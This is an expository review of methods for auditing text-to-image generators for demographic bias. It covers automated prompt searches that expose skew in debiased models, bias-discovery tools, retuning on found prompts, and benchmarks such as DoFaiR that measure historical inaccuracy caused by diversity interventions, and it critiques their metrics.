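*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. In each of 25 rounds, one program had a language model write 15 new prompts, while the other mostly altered the worst prompts it had found so far. The second program consistently found worse prompts, averaged over ten runs on each of four generators. However, the paper's score for prompts counts any lack of variety in the images, such as a dog that always plays on grass, and none of the four generators had been debiased.

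### A search guided by the generator's internals

In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) look for neutral-sounding sentences that make a generator draw mostly one group. Their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, joins two parts. A language model, Mistral 7B, writes the text under an instruction not to mention gender (or race). Small classifiers read the activity in the image model's middle layer and estimate who the finished picture will show. The program looks for the sentence with the highest score:

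score = log(probability that the language model writes the sentence) + λ × log(average probability that the picture shows the target group)

The first term favours natural sentences that follow the instruction, and the second favours skewed pictures. The program builds each sentence with beam search, which keeps several unfinished sentences in play at once:

1. The image model starts ten pictures from random noise and stops halfway, after 25 of 50 rounds.
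2. The language model takes the opening "A photo of a person working as a" and proposes 100 ways to continue it by one word or part of a word.
3. For each of the 100 texts, the image model runs one more round on the ten unfinished pictures. The classifier estimates the probability that each will show, say, a man.
4. The program scores the texts and keeps the best ten.
5. The language model extends those ten into 100 new texts, and the cycle repeats until the sentences end or reach 20 words or word parts.
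6. The program returns the sentence with the highest score.

One prompt takes about 20,000 single rounds of noise removal, or 2.4 minutes on an H100, a chip built for AI work.

The number λ sets how much odd wording the program allows. If a phrase raises the classifier's estimate for "man" from 0.6 to 0.9, a factor of 1.5, the program at λ = 10 will accept it even if it makes the sentence about 58 times less probable (1.5¹⁰). At λ = 100, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times, so the language model's probabilities have very little influence. GPT-5, acting as a judge, gave the prompts found at λ = 100 an average plausibility score of 2.60, compared with 3.76 for prompts that the language model wrote without a search.

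### Results for gender

Plitsis and colleagues ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one, and the other uses DiffLens, from Shi, Li and colleagues' *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). DiffLens translates the activity inside the image model into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. A classifier helps identify the features that contribute most to an attribute such as a person's apparent gender. During generation, DiffLens multiplies those features by a set number or adds a set amount to them.

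For each method of writing prompts, the researchers collected 100 prompts and used a language model to help remove any that gave gender away. They then generated ten pictures per prompt and labelled them with classifiers that Shen and colleagues had trained. These are the average shares of men:

| Prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated occupations | 53% | 49% | 31% |
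| Plain language-model prompts | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Search for men, λ = 10 | 76% | 64% | 45% |
| Search for men, λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned model was almost perfectly balanced on the curated occupation prompts, which use the same sentence as its tuning set. Under the strongest search, men made up 76%. The share was still 73% when the researchers only instructed the language model to favour men while sounding neutral, a test anyone with a chatbot could run. Both figures have a margin of error of 5 points. The search, which uses the model's internals, produced a clearly higher share than the instruction only with DiffLens (67% against 46%).

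The fine-tuning still helped on these harder prompts. The original and fine-tuned models seem to have received the same language-model prompts, so their results are comparable. On the plain prompts, fine-tuning cut the excess of men over an even split from 19 points to 9. On the prompts written to favour men, it cut the excess from 35 points to 23. The search results can't be compared this way, because the program searched each model separately and found different prompts.

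The choice of prompts can change which debiasing method looks best, as it can when red teams test chatbots. On the curated occupations, DiffLens over-corrected to 31% men, 19 points from an even split, while fine-tuning was 1 point away. DiffLens may apply much the same correction whether or not a prompt starts with a strong male skew. On the plain language-model prompts, DiffLens was slightly closer to balance than fine-tuning (6 points away against 9), and under the strongest search for men it was clearly closer (17 against 26).

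The search for prompts that favour women was much less successful. On the fine-tuned model, women made up 51% of people on the curated prompts, 36% on the plain language-model prompts and 42% with the search at either strength. On DiffLens, the strongest search reached 71%, hardly more than the 69% on the curated prompts. The search can find prompts that favour women, since the same search on the original model raised their share from 47% on the curated prompts to 66%.

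Fine-tuning may have weakened the cues that the search relied on, but a low average doesn't mean that no prompts bring the skew back. In the paper's sample pictures from the fine-tuned model, every "futuristic lab scientist" with goggles is a woman, and every "bespectacled scientist in a modern laboratory" is a man.

### Results for race

For race, the labels have four categories, so balance means 25% each. The "white" category also includes Latino and Middle Eastern people. Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts that favour white people and, separately, for prompts that favour Black people:

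| Prompts | White, fine-tuned | White, DiffLens | Black, fine-tuned | Black, DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated occupations | 28% | 46% | 23% | 40% |
| Plain language-model prompts | 48% | 59% | 13% | 24% |
| Language model told to favour the group | 54% | 59% | 13% | 24% |
| Search for the group, λ = 10 | 41% | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| Search for the group, λ = 100 | 40% | 60% | 19% | 24% |

The first two rows show that debiasing worked much better on the curated occupations than on the plain language-model prompts. The two sets were about equally skewed beforehand, with the original model's share of white people at 77% on the curated set and 76% on the plain prompts. Fine-tuning removed about 94% of the excess over 25% on the curated set, but only about 55% on the plain prompts. The plain prompts were not adversarial, since the language model had only been asked for a one-sentence prompt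 about a person, without any mention of race.

The search for white people then slightly reduced the skew, giving a share of about 40% instead of 48%. A working search should find prompts that produce at least as much skew as its starting point. This one may have failed because the internal classifiers were trained on the original model's activity and don't predict race as reliably after fine-tuning. The search results for race are therefore only weak evidence that the fine-tuned model is robust, and they don't outweigh the good evidence from the plain prompts that it isn't.

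The curated prompts describe "the face of" someone in a given job, while the language model wrote longer sentences about jobs it chose itself. The drop in performance could come from the new wording, the new jobs or the added details, and the study doesn't separate them. The same problem affects the gender results.

### Which found prompts count as failures

Some of the prompts the search found aren't neutral. One describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being", and another an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl". A generator that draws a woman for the first has followed the prompt, and most people would say the same of the second. Another prompt, from a search that began with a person and an object, names a well-known woman by mentioning an "Angela Davis-style beret".

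The filter for prompts that reveal gender removed 22% of the prompts from the strongest search for images of men on the fine-tuned model, but none of the plain language-model prompts. With so many to remove, the filter probably missed some, so a person should read every found prompt before counting it as a failure.

Other cues reflect real stereotypes. On the original model, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. "Artist" alone gave 58% men, adding "focusing intently" raised that to 79%, and adding "ethereally beautiful" gave 84% women. Men also appeared more often with computers and saxophones, and women with libraries and gardens. For nurses, searching for prompts that produce men raised the share of men from 40% to 61%.

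These phrases may matter more than an ordinary change of scene. Kolli and colleagues found that demographic cues remained very common when the place or activity changed, though they tested newer models.

The evidence for single prompts is weak, because each one has at most ten labelled pictures. A medical professional with a stethoscope was male in six of nine pictures, and one with a clipboard in three of ten, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper lists one prompt, about a violinist in a sunlit studio, under both female bias and balance, with the same 44–56 split in each list. The averages over about 100 prompts are much more reliable. The labels are binary, so they can't record the blended faces that fine-tuning sometimes produces.

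Finding such a prompt also doesn't show how often people write similar ones. A tester can estimate this by searching a log of real requests for the cue, such as "intense focus". If the cue appears in 0.5% of neutral prompts and raises the share of men from 50% to 90%, it shifts the overall share by only 0.2 points. Users who type those words would still get badly skewed pictures, so the developer may want to fix the problem. But the result wouldn't show that the debiasing fails for 90% of users, or even for 1%.

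### Newer generators and outside testers

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model. Plitsis and colleagues also tried four newer ones, none of them debiased, using a language model told to favour one gender as the comparison:

| Model | Men: told to favour | Men: best search | Women: told to favour | Women: best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 91% | 90% | 44% | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 95% | 50% | 83% |
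| FLUX | 81% | 68% | 68% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79% | 71% | 47% | 36% |

On the two older designs, the search was especially useful for finding prompts that favour women. On FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the plain instruction did better than the search for both genders. The researchers could use only one unfinished picture per candidate on those two models instead of ten, which made the search noisier, so it is too early to conclude that newer designs resist this kind of search. These results also can't show whether debiased versions of newer models would hold up.

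The search also needs to read the image model's internal activity, which a company's customers can't do. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using only finished pictures. Each round of their search has 15 prompts. For each prompt, a program generates 15 pictures and a language model writes 15 more specific versions, such as "a female doctor" for "a doctor". CLIP then compares the pictures with these versions. If several versions have no matching picture, the generator is leaving out plausible readings of the prompt. The program keeps the five worst prompts, has the language model alter each one in two ways, and adds five random prompts for the next round.

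The resulting ranking of occupations by skew had a correlation of 0.72 with the real imbalance in US jobs. In a survey that paired prompts found by the search with random ones, most participants judged the random prompt less biased in 36 of 40 pairs. The default search counts every kind of sameness, so most of what it finds concerns settings. A tester interested in people has to tell the language model to vary only attributes such as gender, race and age. With that restriction, the search found a prompt for which a version of FLUX drew only male scientists.

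A full run of 25 rounds takes 5,625 pictures, which could be expensive on a paid product. Searching an open model and then testing the prompts it turns up on the product is cheaper. Prompts that Cohen and colleagues found on one generator usually gave poor variety on the other three as well, though each generator did worst on the prompts found on it.

Testers can also write such prompts by hand. In *An Adversarial-Attack Approach to Assess Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Gangadharan, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) added words with positive or negative associations to prompts and reported that small changes could greatly alter who appears. They generated 324 pictures from 54 prompts and six models. That works out to one picture per prompt on each model, which is too few to show a skew on any single prompt.

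### Tools that suggest what to look for

A search that checks only for men or women will miss a skew in an attribute the tester hasn't thought of. Open-ended tools first use a language model to suggest attributes to check. *OpenBias* (2024) starts from a set of captions. The language model proposes possible biases and questions about them, and a second model answers the questions for each generated picture. A program then combines the answers for related pictures to estimate how severe each bias is.

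Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, analyse one prompt at a time:

1. GPT-3 lists attributes on which the pictures might be skewed.
2. For each attribute, it writes counterfactual prompts, which change only that attribute. For "a philosopher", one of these asks for a Native American philosopher.
3. The image generator draws 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual.
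4. A vision-language model describes the pictures, and a program measures how much the descriptions overlap.
5. If the original pictures resemble one counterfactual much more than the others, the program reports a strong skew.

With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the philosophers turned out to be mostly Greek, which a test of gender alone would have missed.

People agreed with 90% of the attributes GPT-3 suggested, but GPT-3 suggested only 54% of the attributes people considered relevant. That share rose to 87% when the study counted only common social attributes such as gender and age. GPT-3's list is therefore a good starting point for social biases but less complete for other attributes.

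The suggestions can also be irrelevant to the pictures. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, OpenBias generated questions about a person's gender and age from a caption about a person holding a hot dog, but no person was visible in the pictures. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports an accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias, against 91.6% for its own detector. However, the test covered attributes such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, which OpenBias wasn't designed to detect, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two compare on gender or race.

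In *RAIGen*, Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that tools like OpenBias mainly identify the dominant group, and suppressing that group doesn't guarantee that the others will appear equally often. DiffLens had this problem on the curated occupations. It brought the white share down to 46%, but Black people made up another 40%, which left at most 14% for the two Asian categories.

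RAIGen instead looks inside the image model for features that are rarely active but produce distinctive pictures:

minority score = distinctiveness × (1 − how often the feature is active)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. For doctors, this may show that the model can draw a woman, or a doctor in a suit, but seldom does. A tester still needs a list of groups that ought to appear, because this won't reveal a group that the model never draws.

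### Retuning on found prompts

Developers can put found prompts into the tuning set. Plitsis and colleagues tried this with the fine-tuned model, which had already had 10,000 training steps. They gave it 2,000 more on prompts from their search, then compared it with a version tuned only on standard occupation prompts. These are the shares of men:

| Test prompts | Standard prompts only | Found prompts added |
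|---|---|---|
| Plain language-model prompts | 57% | 45% |
| Search for men, λ = 10 | 60% | 41% |
| Search for men, λ = 100 | 71% | 47% |

The program appears to have run a new search on each version. This is essential because a retuned model could pass on the old prompts and still fail on similar ones. The strongest search no longer produced a majority of men, which is encouraging for a fairly short round of training.

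It is less clear that the model is now balanced. The search for prompts that produce men ended at 41% men, which suggests that the correction may have gone too far, and the researchers don't report a search for prompts that produce women on the retuned model. The new search also used the same method that supplied the training prompts, so the retuning may have reduced the skew for the phrases that method tends to find without making the model more robust to other wording.

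Measuring progress with a score other than the training reward helps to detect when a model is exploiting that reward. *HoloFair* (2026) tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a reward for balanced pictures, but checks saved versions of the model with a separate score that combines variety on neutral prompts with stability on prompts containing a context that tends to trigger bias. As the reward rose, this score also rose, to about 0.67, which suggests that the model wasn't merely exploiting the reward.

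Chinchure and colleagues' evaluation is weaker in this respect. They used pictures from male and female counterfactual prompts to train a correction for 11 occupations, and then seem to have scored the corrected model on the same occupations by its similarity to the same kinds of pictures.

A sounder procedure would go as follows:

1. Read the found prompts and set aside any that state or clearly imply the attribute. They can serve as explicit prompts.
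2. Generate a fresh batch of pictures for each remaining prompt, and keep those that are still skewed.
3. Group the prompts by the cue that seems responsible, such as concentration, clothing or tools. D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *GradBias*, offer a way to estimate which words influence the bias, and removing one phrase at a time is a simple check.
4. Put some groups into the tuning set and hold the others back. If the skew shrinks only for cues in the tuning set, the developer has patched a list of phrases.
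5. Search again in both directions, with a different language model or a different search method.
6. Repeat the random held-out test and the explicit and historical prompts, to check that the repair hasn't caused new errors elsewhere.

If the second search finds nothing, the tester should report how long it ran, which groups it targeted and which prompts it could have generated. A search limited to 20 words after "A photo of a person working as a" can't rule out failures in a request for a wedding photo.

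## Detecting historical inaccuracy caused by diversity tuning

Image generators get the past wrong even without diversity tuning, so a picture of an Asian woman in a German uniform of 1943 doesn't by itself show that tuning caused the error. To find the cause, a tester has to run the same historical prompts with and without the tuning and compare both sets of pictures with the historical record.

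### Running every prompt twice

1. The tester chooses historical prompts and writes down who took part in each event, using sources that the generator won't receive.
2. The generator draws each prompt with the diversity measure on and again with it off. For a prompt rewriter, "off" means skipping the rewriting step. For fine-tuning, it means using the original model.
3. A labeller who doesn't know which version produced a picture records the perceived race and gender of the people in it.
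4. A program marks each picture right or wrong and sorts the prompts by their pair of results.

Suppose 100 prompts come out like this:

| | Right with the measure | Wrong with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong without it | 5 | 20 |

With diversity tuning on, 35 pictures are historically inaccurate, but 20 of those prompts also produced inaccurate pictures without it. The tuning introduced errors in the other 15 and corrected five others. Attributing all 35 to the tuning would more than double the number of errors it introduced. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur only about 4% of the time.

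Some prompts will switch because new starting noise gives a new picture. Using the same noise for both versions reduces this, where the generator allows it. The tester can also run the unmodified version twice and count how many prompts switch between runs.

### How DoFaiR's labels came about

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark for demographic factuality, or how well the groups shown in a picture match those who took part in the event. It has 756 entries, 600 for race and 156 for gender. Each entry names an event, a role in it (such as the local population when the People's Republic of China was founded), the dominant group in that role and all the groups involved.

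The researchers automated most of the work:

1. They asked the language model GPT-4o for famous events from 1700 to 2024 on six continents, specifying each time which race or gender should be in the majority. GPT-4o also named three roles per event.
2. GPT-4o wrote search queries about who filled each role, and a program collected passages from Wikipedia pages.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and named the dominant and involved groups, citing the text that supported each answer. The researchers dropped answers without evidence.
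4. They removed entries that gave the gender away, kept one role per event and evened out the continents.

Two people then checked 130 entries. On average, they judged 92% of the dominant-race labels and 93% of the labels for races involved correct. The corresponding figures for gender were 88% and 100%, but they came from only 30 entries. So perhaps one race label in 13 is wrong. These errors matter more when judging a single event than when comparing two versions on the same 600 events.

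The labels also involve some guesswork about race. One sample query given to GPT-4o, "Are Chinese people East Asian?", relies on nationality to infer race. This gives a reasonable dominant group for most events in China but can overlook minorities.

### What the scores measure

For each entry, Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for a picture of "faces of the representative people" in the role. They repeated the request with each of two diversity instructions from earlier research. For race, one adds "from diverse racial groups" and the other adds "if all individuals can be" a member of the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". The gender versions are similar. The FairFace classifier then sorted the faces into seven races or two genders.

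Three of the four scores are simple averages over pictures:

dominant-group accuracy = groups correctly shown as dominant or not dominant / all groups

involved-group accuracy = groups correctly shown as present or absent / all groups

excess diversity = (number of groups in the picture − number on record) / all groups

The fourth, an F-1 score, combines how well the picture includes the groups that were present with how well it leaves out the others.

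The first two scores give credit for every group that a picture correctly leaves out, which makes bad pictures look respectable. Suppose the record shows only white people:

| Picture | Dominant-group accuracy | Involved-group accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All Black | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| Mostly white, some Black and East Asian people | 100% | 71% | +29% |

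The all-Black picture gets two of the seven labels wrong, white and Black, so it scores 5/7, or 71%, even though everyone in it is shown as the wrong race. Its excess diversity is zero, the ideal score, because that measure counts how many groups appear, not which ones.

If one picture shows two groups too many and another shows two too few, the average error is zero, so a tester should report surpluses and shortfalls separately.

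None of the scores measures proportions. As long as the dominant group stays the same, one Black soldier among ten scores the same as five, because both count as Black people being present.

### What the instructions did to DALL·E 3

These are the results for race:

| Score | No instruction | "From diverse racial groups" | "Irrespective of their skin color or races" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-group accuracy | 77.4% | 72.3% | 72.2% |
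| Involved-group accuracy | 64.9% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Excess diversity | 19.0% | 28.4% | 31.0% |

The fall of about 5 points in the first row is larger than it looks. If every picture and every record had one dominant group, the score could only range from 71% to 100%, so a 5-point fall would mean that about 18 more pictures in 100 had the wrong majority group.

The scores are also surprisingly low. Under the same assumption, picking the dominant group at random would score 75.5%, so DALL·E 3 scored barely above chance without an instruction and below it with one. Ties may partly explain this. If a picture shows one person from each of four races, all four count as dominant, and at least three of those labels are wrong when the record has a single dominant group.

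The other two rows are easier to read as numbers of races. Without an instruction, the average picture was wrong on 2.5 of the seven races and showed 1.3 races too many. With an instruction, it was wrong on about 3.0 and showed about 2.1 too many. The instructions made the pictures less accurate, but most of the measured error was present without them.

Part of that error probably comes from the classifier. If it mislabels the race of one face in ten and its errors are independent, it will find at least one extra race in about 65% of pictures that show ten people of the same race. As in other before-and-after comparisons, the difference between the two versions' error rates is more reliable than either rate alone.

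The instructions affected Stable Diffusion 2.0 less. Its dominant-group accuracy for race fell from 78.2% to 76.1% with the first instruction and to 77.4% with the second, and its involved-group accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.6% and 60.8%, respectively. The model may simply have given less weight to the added words.

For gender, the instructions lowered DALL·E 3's involved-group accuracy from 78.4% to about 71%, but one of the two results behind that figure needs checking against the published version of the paper before anyone uses it. For the instruction asking for diverse genders, all four of DALL·E 3's scores match Stable Diffusion's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The other instruction gave a similar result (69.7%), so accuracy probably did fall.

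Wan and colleagues conclude that the generators handle race less accurately than gender. The raw scores aren't directly comparable, because a wholly wrong picture gets 71% for race and zero for gender. Allowing for this strengthens their conclusion, because DALL·E 3's 77.4% for race is close to what random choices would give, while its 82.8% for gender is far above the 50% they would give.

Their headline figure, an average increase in excess diversity of 181.66%, is less helpful. It matches the average of DALL·E 3's increases for race (57%) and gender (307%). The gender increase is so large because the starting value was only 5.2%. The average picture went from 0.1 genders too many to 0.4. Surpluses and shortfalls cancel out in the starting value, so a percentage increase from it means little.

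Entry by entry, the instructions increased racial diversity in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. For gender, the figures were 38.6%, 68.1% and 26.3%. When diversity increased, accuracy stayed the same or improved about a third of the time, as one would expect when the real group was mixed. Some pictures become more diverse by chance alone, so comparing these percentages with a repeat run of the unchanged prompts would make them stronger evidence.

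### Was the baseline free of intervention?

DALL·E 3 has several parts, and a tester outside OpenAI can't switch all of them off. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT writes prompts for the image model and refuses to in some contexts, and classifiers check the user's input. Baum and Villasenor found that the expanded description of "a group of rich people" contained the word "diverse". DoFaiR's prompts are also for images of groups of people, so the system could have added the same word to some of them without instruction from the researchers. The word "representative" in DoFaiR's prompts might also encourage variety.

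If hidden prompt rewriting had already diversified the pictures made without an instruction, the study compared some diversification with more of it, and the true effect is larger than the measured one. But Stable Diffusion 2.0 has no built-in language model to rewrite prompts, and its accuracy for race without an instruction was almost the same as DALL·E 3's. Hidden rewriting therefore probably doesn't explain most of the original error. A tester can check this by saving the expanded prompt with each picture, if the product returns it, and separately analysing the pictures whose prompts mention race or gender.

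DoFaiR's diversity instructions are also an imperfect model of how developers debias generators. When a user types "from diverse racial groups", a generator that shows several races is following an explicit request. DoFaiR shows what happens when a developer adds such words to every prompt, but not what fine-tuning or an edited embedding would do to images of the same events. Fu and colleagues tried only three historical prompts on their embedding method, so testing corrections of that kind on DoFaiR's 600 race entries would add a lot of evidence.

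### Supplying the facts first

Wan and colleagues propose a remedy called fact-augmented intervention. Before DALL·E 3 draws anything, a language model works out who took part in the event and adds this to the prompt, next to the diversity instruction. In one version, the language model relies on what it already knows. In the other, it summarises passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The researchers compared both with a plain request to "think step by step". These are the results for race, averaged over the two diversity instructions:

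| Version | Dominant-group accuracy | Involved-group accuracy | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| Diversity instruction only | 72.2% | 56.5% | 29.7% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 78.5% | 63.9% | 22.3% |
| With the language model's own knowledge | 78.6% | 63.5% | 24.1% |
| With retrieved facts | 79.6% | 69.0% | 14.7% |

Retrieved facts more than offset the accuracy lost to diversity tuning, although the average picture was still wrong on about 2.2 of the seven races. For gender, the facts reduced excess diversity from about 21% to 8.5% with one instruction and to 0.9% with the other.

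Step-by-step reasoning failed for gender, where excess diversity stayed above 22%. In some cases the language model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, then generated a plan to change this because it was following an instruction to diversify. For race, however, reasoning alone restored most of the lost accuracy and did about as well as the model's own knowledge, so the paper's description of reasoning as a failure holds only for gender.

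In the paper's test of retrieval, the remedy uses the same kind of queries and the same Wikipedia search that produced the correct answers, so both can contain the same errors. If an article leaves out the women who took part in a strike, both the label and the retrieved facts will include only men, and an all-male picture will be scored as fully accurate. The human check suggests that such errors affect a small minority of labels. Still, a fairer test would use labels from historians working with sources that the generator can't retrieve.

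The remedy also needs an image model that can follow long prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced no meaningful pictures from the lengthened prompts, so all these results come from DALL·E 3. Because DoFaiR contains only historical events, it can't show whether the remedy preserves variety when variety is appropriate. Deleting the diversity instruction would also have done fairly well on it, so the test needs neutral prompts alongside the historical ones.

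*Beyond Overcorrection* used its benchmark, DivBench, which includes both, to compare three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The simplest steered every picture towards a random gender and race. The other two first had the language model Llama 3 repeatedly complete a sentence about whose face "a pope" or "a farmer" has, and took the majority answer. One then steered the picture towards the groups that answer permitted, and the other wrote those groups into the prompt.

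Random steering added variety but inserted groups where they didn't belong. Writing the permitted groups into the prompt gave the best results on both kinds of error, ahead of the uncorrected model and Adobe's Firefly. The question the language model is asked seems to matter. Sakurai and Sato's rewriter asks for every attribute value that could apply, which encourages long lists, while this one asks who the person is. But the entries are short phrases such as "samurai" and "nun", so they give a tester little information about groups at specific events.

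Its results make the conflict between accuracy and diversity look less severe than some research implies. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, collected 19 real-world statistics, wrote factual and fairness-related queries around them, and proved that there is an inherent trade-off between factuality and fairness. A simple case shows why some trade-off is unavoidable. If a group was all male, its total variation distance from an even split is 0.5. Any set of pictures must then satisfy

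distance from the record + distance from an even split ≥ 0.5

so no set can match both. But the limit applies to a single set of pictures judged against two targets. A generator can match the record for "a US senator in 1850" and an even split for "someone walking a dog", as long as it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

### Historical errors without diversity tuning

Some generators show people who are unlikely for the historical period even without diversity tuning. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods from the 17th to the 21st century, in prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell each generated ten images per prompt, 30,000 in total, without any added diversity measure.

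Compared with GPT-4o's estimates of the historical shares, FLUX.1 drew too many men for most activities and centuries, including for cooking and dining, where the estimates put women in the majority until the 20th century. But for education in the 17th and 18th centuries, FLUX.1 leaned towards women, while the estimates were mostly men. Someone who saw only those pictures could easily have blamed diversity tuning. The three models also showed too many white people overall, though they sometimes showed too many non-white people for activities such as religion and agriculture.

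These comparisons depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o's estimates. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked the estimates against published statistics for education, agriculture and work, and found an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The statistics start in the 19th century and are broken down by continent, not race, so the racial estimates and everything before 1800 remain unchecked. The prompts also don't name a place. An 18th-century farmer could be in Bengal or Bavaria, so the expected racial mix depends on which parts of the world the estimate covers. The finding on early education is a useful warning, but DoFaiR's labels for specific events are stronger evidence of error.

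The study also looked for anachronisms, such as headphones in the 18th century or a laptop in the 1930s. GPT-4o listed objects that would be out of place and wrote a yes-or-no question about each, and three vision-language models voted on the answers. The models flagged anachronisms in 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 19th century and 25% of those of the 1930s. Anachronisms can help explain why a picture shows an improbable crowd. If it also shows a smartphone, the generator may have ignored the date altogether, and removing the diversity measure won't fix that.

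However, the vote agreed with human judges on only 75% of pictures. If that rate held for the 1930s pictures, people could flag anywhere from none to 50% of them. Subtler errors are even harder to detect. *AnachroBench* (2026), which tests how vision-language models judge historical consistency, uses scenes from 1870 to 1929 and objects that spread only after 1930. It leaves out cases that depend on when something reached a particular country, because these would require expert historians. Questions about who was present at an event often require similar expertise, so an automatic judge's success at spotting laptops is weak evidence that it can answer them.

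Historical prompts also change picture style, which affects the labelling. For the 17th century, 93% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures looked like engravings, while the other two models mostly produced paintings. Asking for photorealism lowered the share only to 83%. Face classifiers learn mainly from photographs, so a tester should check their labels by hand on engraved and painted faces from the same generator before trusting the counts.

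### Generators that look things up

A generator that searches the web before drawing could in principle do what fact-augmented intervention does. *Gen-Searcher* (March 2026) reported that only a few proprietary models, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, could search first, and that they retrieved only text. It describes a search agent trained to browse several sources and also collect reference pictures. Adding the agent raised Qwen-Image's score on WISE, a test of world knowledge in generated pictures, from 0.62 to 0.77.

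Reference pictures may be the wrong source for historical groups. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) analysed 20,840 prompts from a working image platform and found that some requests depend on a character's exact appearance, while others depend on written facts. A timeline of Chinese dynasties, for example, needs names and dates that pictures can't reliably supply. Who served in a regiment or signed a treaty is also usually recorded in writing. An image search might return a film still or a painting made a century later, and the generator would then copy the casting director's or painter's choices.

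A generator with better general knowledge may still show the wrong people. It could look up the correct uniform and flag, then add a random ethnicity. *TempViz* (2026), a human evaluation of five recent generators, scores a picture's subject separately from its fit with the stated time, and a tester could likewise score the people separately. *WorldGenBench* (2025) would be a good starting point for wider coverage. It has 732 prompts on history, culture and geography, three for each of 244 countries and regions. Each prompt has a checklist of details the picture should contain. Adding the expected participants to those checklists would extend the test far beyond DoFaiR's six continents.

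Evidence from 2025 suggests that indiscriminate diversification has become uncommon, since only Firefly stood out for it in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Other historical errors remained common in the open models that De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić tested. It is still unclear whether search solves the demographic part of the problem, because WISE scores don't measure it. A direct test would be to generate images of DoFaiR's events under all four combinations of search on or off and diversity intervention on or off. If search helps, the intervention should reduce demographic accuracy much less when search is on.

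### Thin and one-sided records

DoFaiR dropped entries for which GPT-4o found no evidence. That was sensible, but it limits the benchmark to relatively well-documented events. Users also ask for images of market crowds, sailors and rebels whose demographic make-up nobody recorded.

If historical sources don't mention a group, that is only weak evidence that the group was absent. Sources on a port city may name its merchants but not its labourers, so a group that did much of the work may be missing from the label, and a picture that includes it will count as wrong. It is better to label each group as documented as present, documented as absent, or unknown, and have the program score only the first two. If the sources show whether five of seven races were present, a picture can earn at most five points, and the tester reports that two were unknown. If they show this for only one or two races,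 the prompt isn't much use for measuring accuracy.

Illustrators of oral history face the same difficulty. With each request, the system in *What Gets Lost When Memory Becomes Media?* (2026) gives the image model an excerpt from the testimony, a description of the period and a limit on creative licence. It forbids changes to a character's apparent ancestry or broad skin tone range from one picture to the next. It also asks for illustrations instead of photorealistic images, which makes the pictures harder to mistake for documents. A tester can compare each picture with the excerpt to check which details come from the witness and which the generator invented. The rule about ancestry only ensures consistency, so if the first picture is wrong, the rest will repeat the mistake.

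### Mixed groups shown as uniform

Accuracy can also require more diversity than the generator shows. By the end of the American Civil War, about a tenth of the Union Army's soldiers were Black, most of them in separate regiments under white officers. A set of pictures showing only white Union soldiers is therefore inaccurate, but DoFaiR's scores would barely reflect this. If white soldiers are classed as the dominant group and both groups as involved, each all-white picture would score 100% for the dominant group, 86% for involved groups and −14% for excess diversity. A second picture with one group too many would cancel out the −14%.

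The tester also has to decide whether the historical record applies to each picture or to the whole set. About one in ten portraits of single Union soldiers should show a Black man, but a generator that matched this share would still show none in 12% of sets of 20 portraits. Because the army was segregated, most pictures of regiments should show white regiments, and a few should show Black ones. A correction that put a few Black soldiers into every regiment would be inaccurate even if it matched the overall share.

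Coarse labels can also penalize accurate images. *Beyond Overcorrection* assigns "roman legionary" to a single racial category, but Rome also recruited legionaries in North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. A generator that varied their appearance within reason would lose points even though its images were more accurate than the label. The paper acknowledges that its method is only one of many valid ways to assign groups.

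### Fiction and deliberate reimagining

Some prompts refer to history without asking for an accurate picture of it. These three need different right outputs:

| Prompt | Right output |
|---|---|
| "The signing of the US Declaration of Independence" | The people on record |
| "A stage musical about the signing, with a Black cast" | Black performers in every picture |
| "The founding council of a fantasy kingdom" | A mix close to the declared target |

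A system that always looks up the facts could fail the second prompt by replacing the cast with white men, or by refusing because the scene is inaccurate. Tests of any fact-based fix should therefore include prompts that explicitly reimagine history, and count unwanted corrections as errors, just as they count unwanted insertions.

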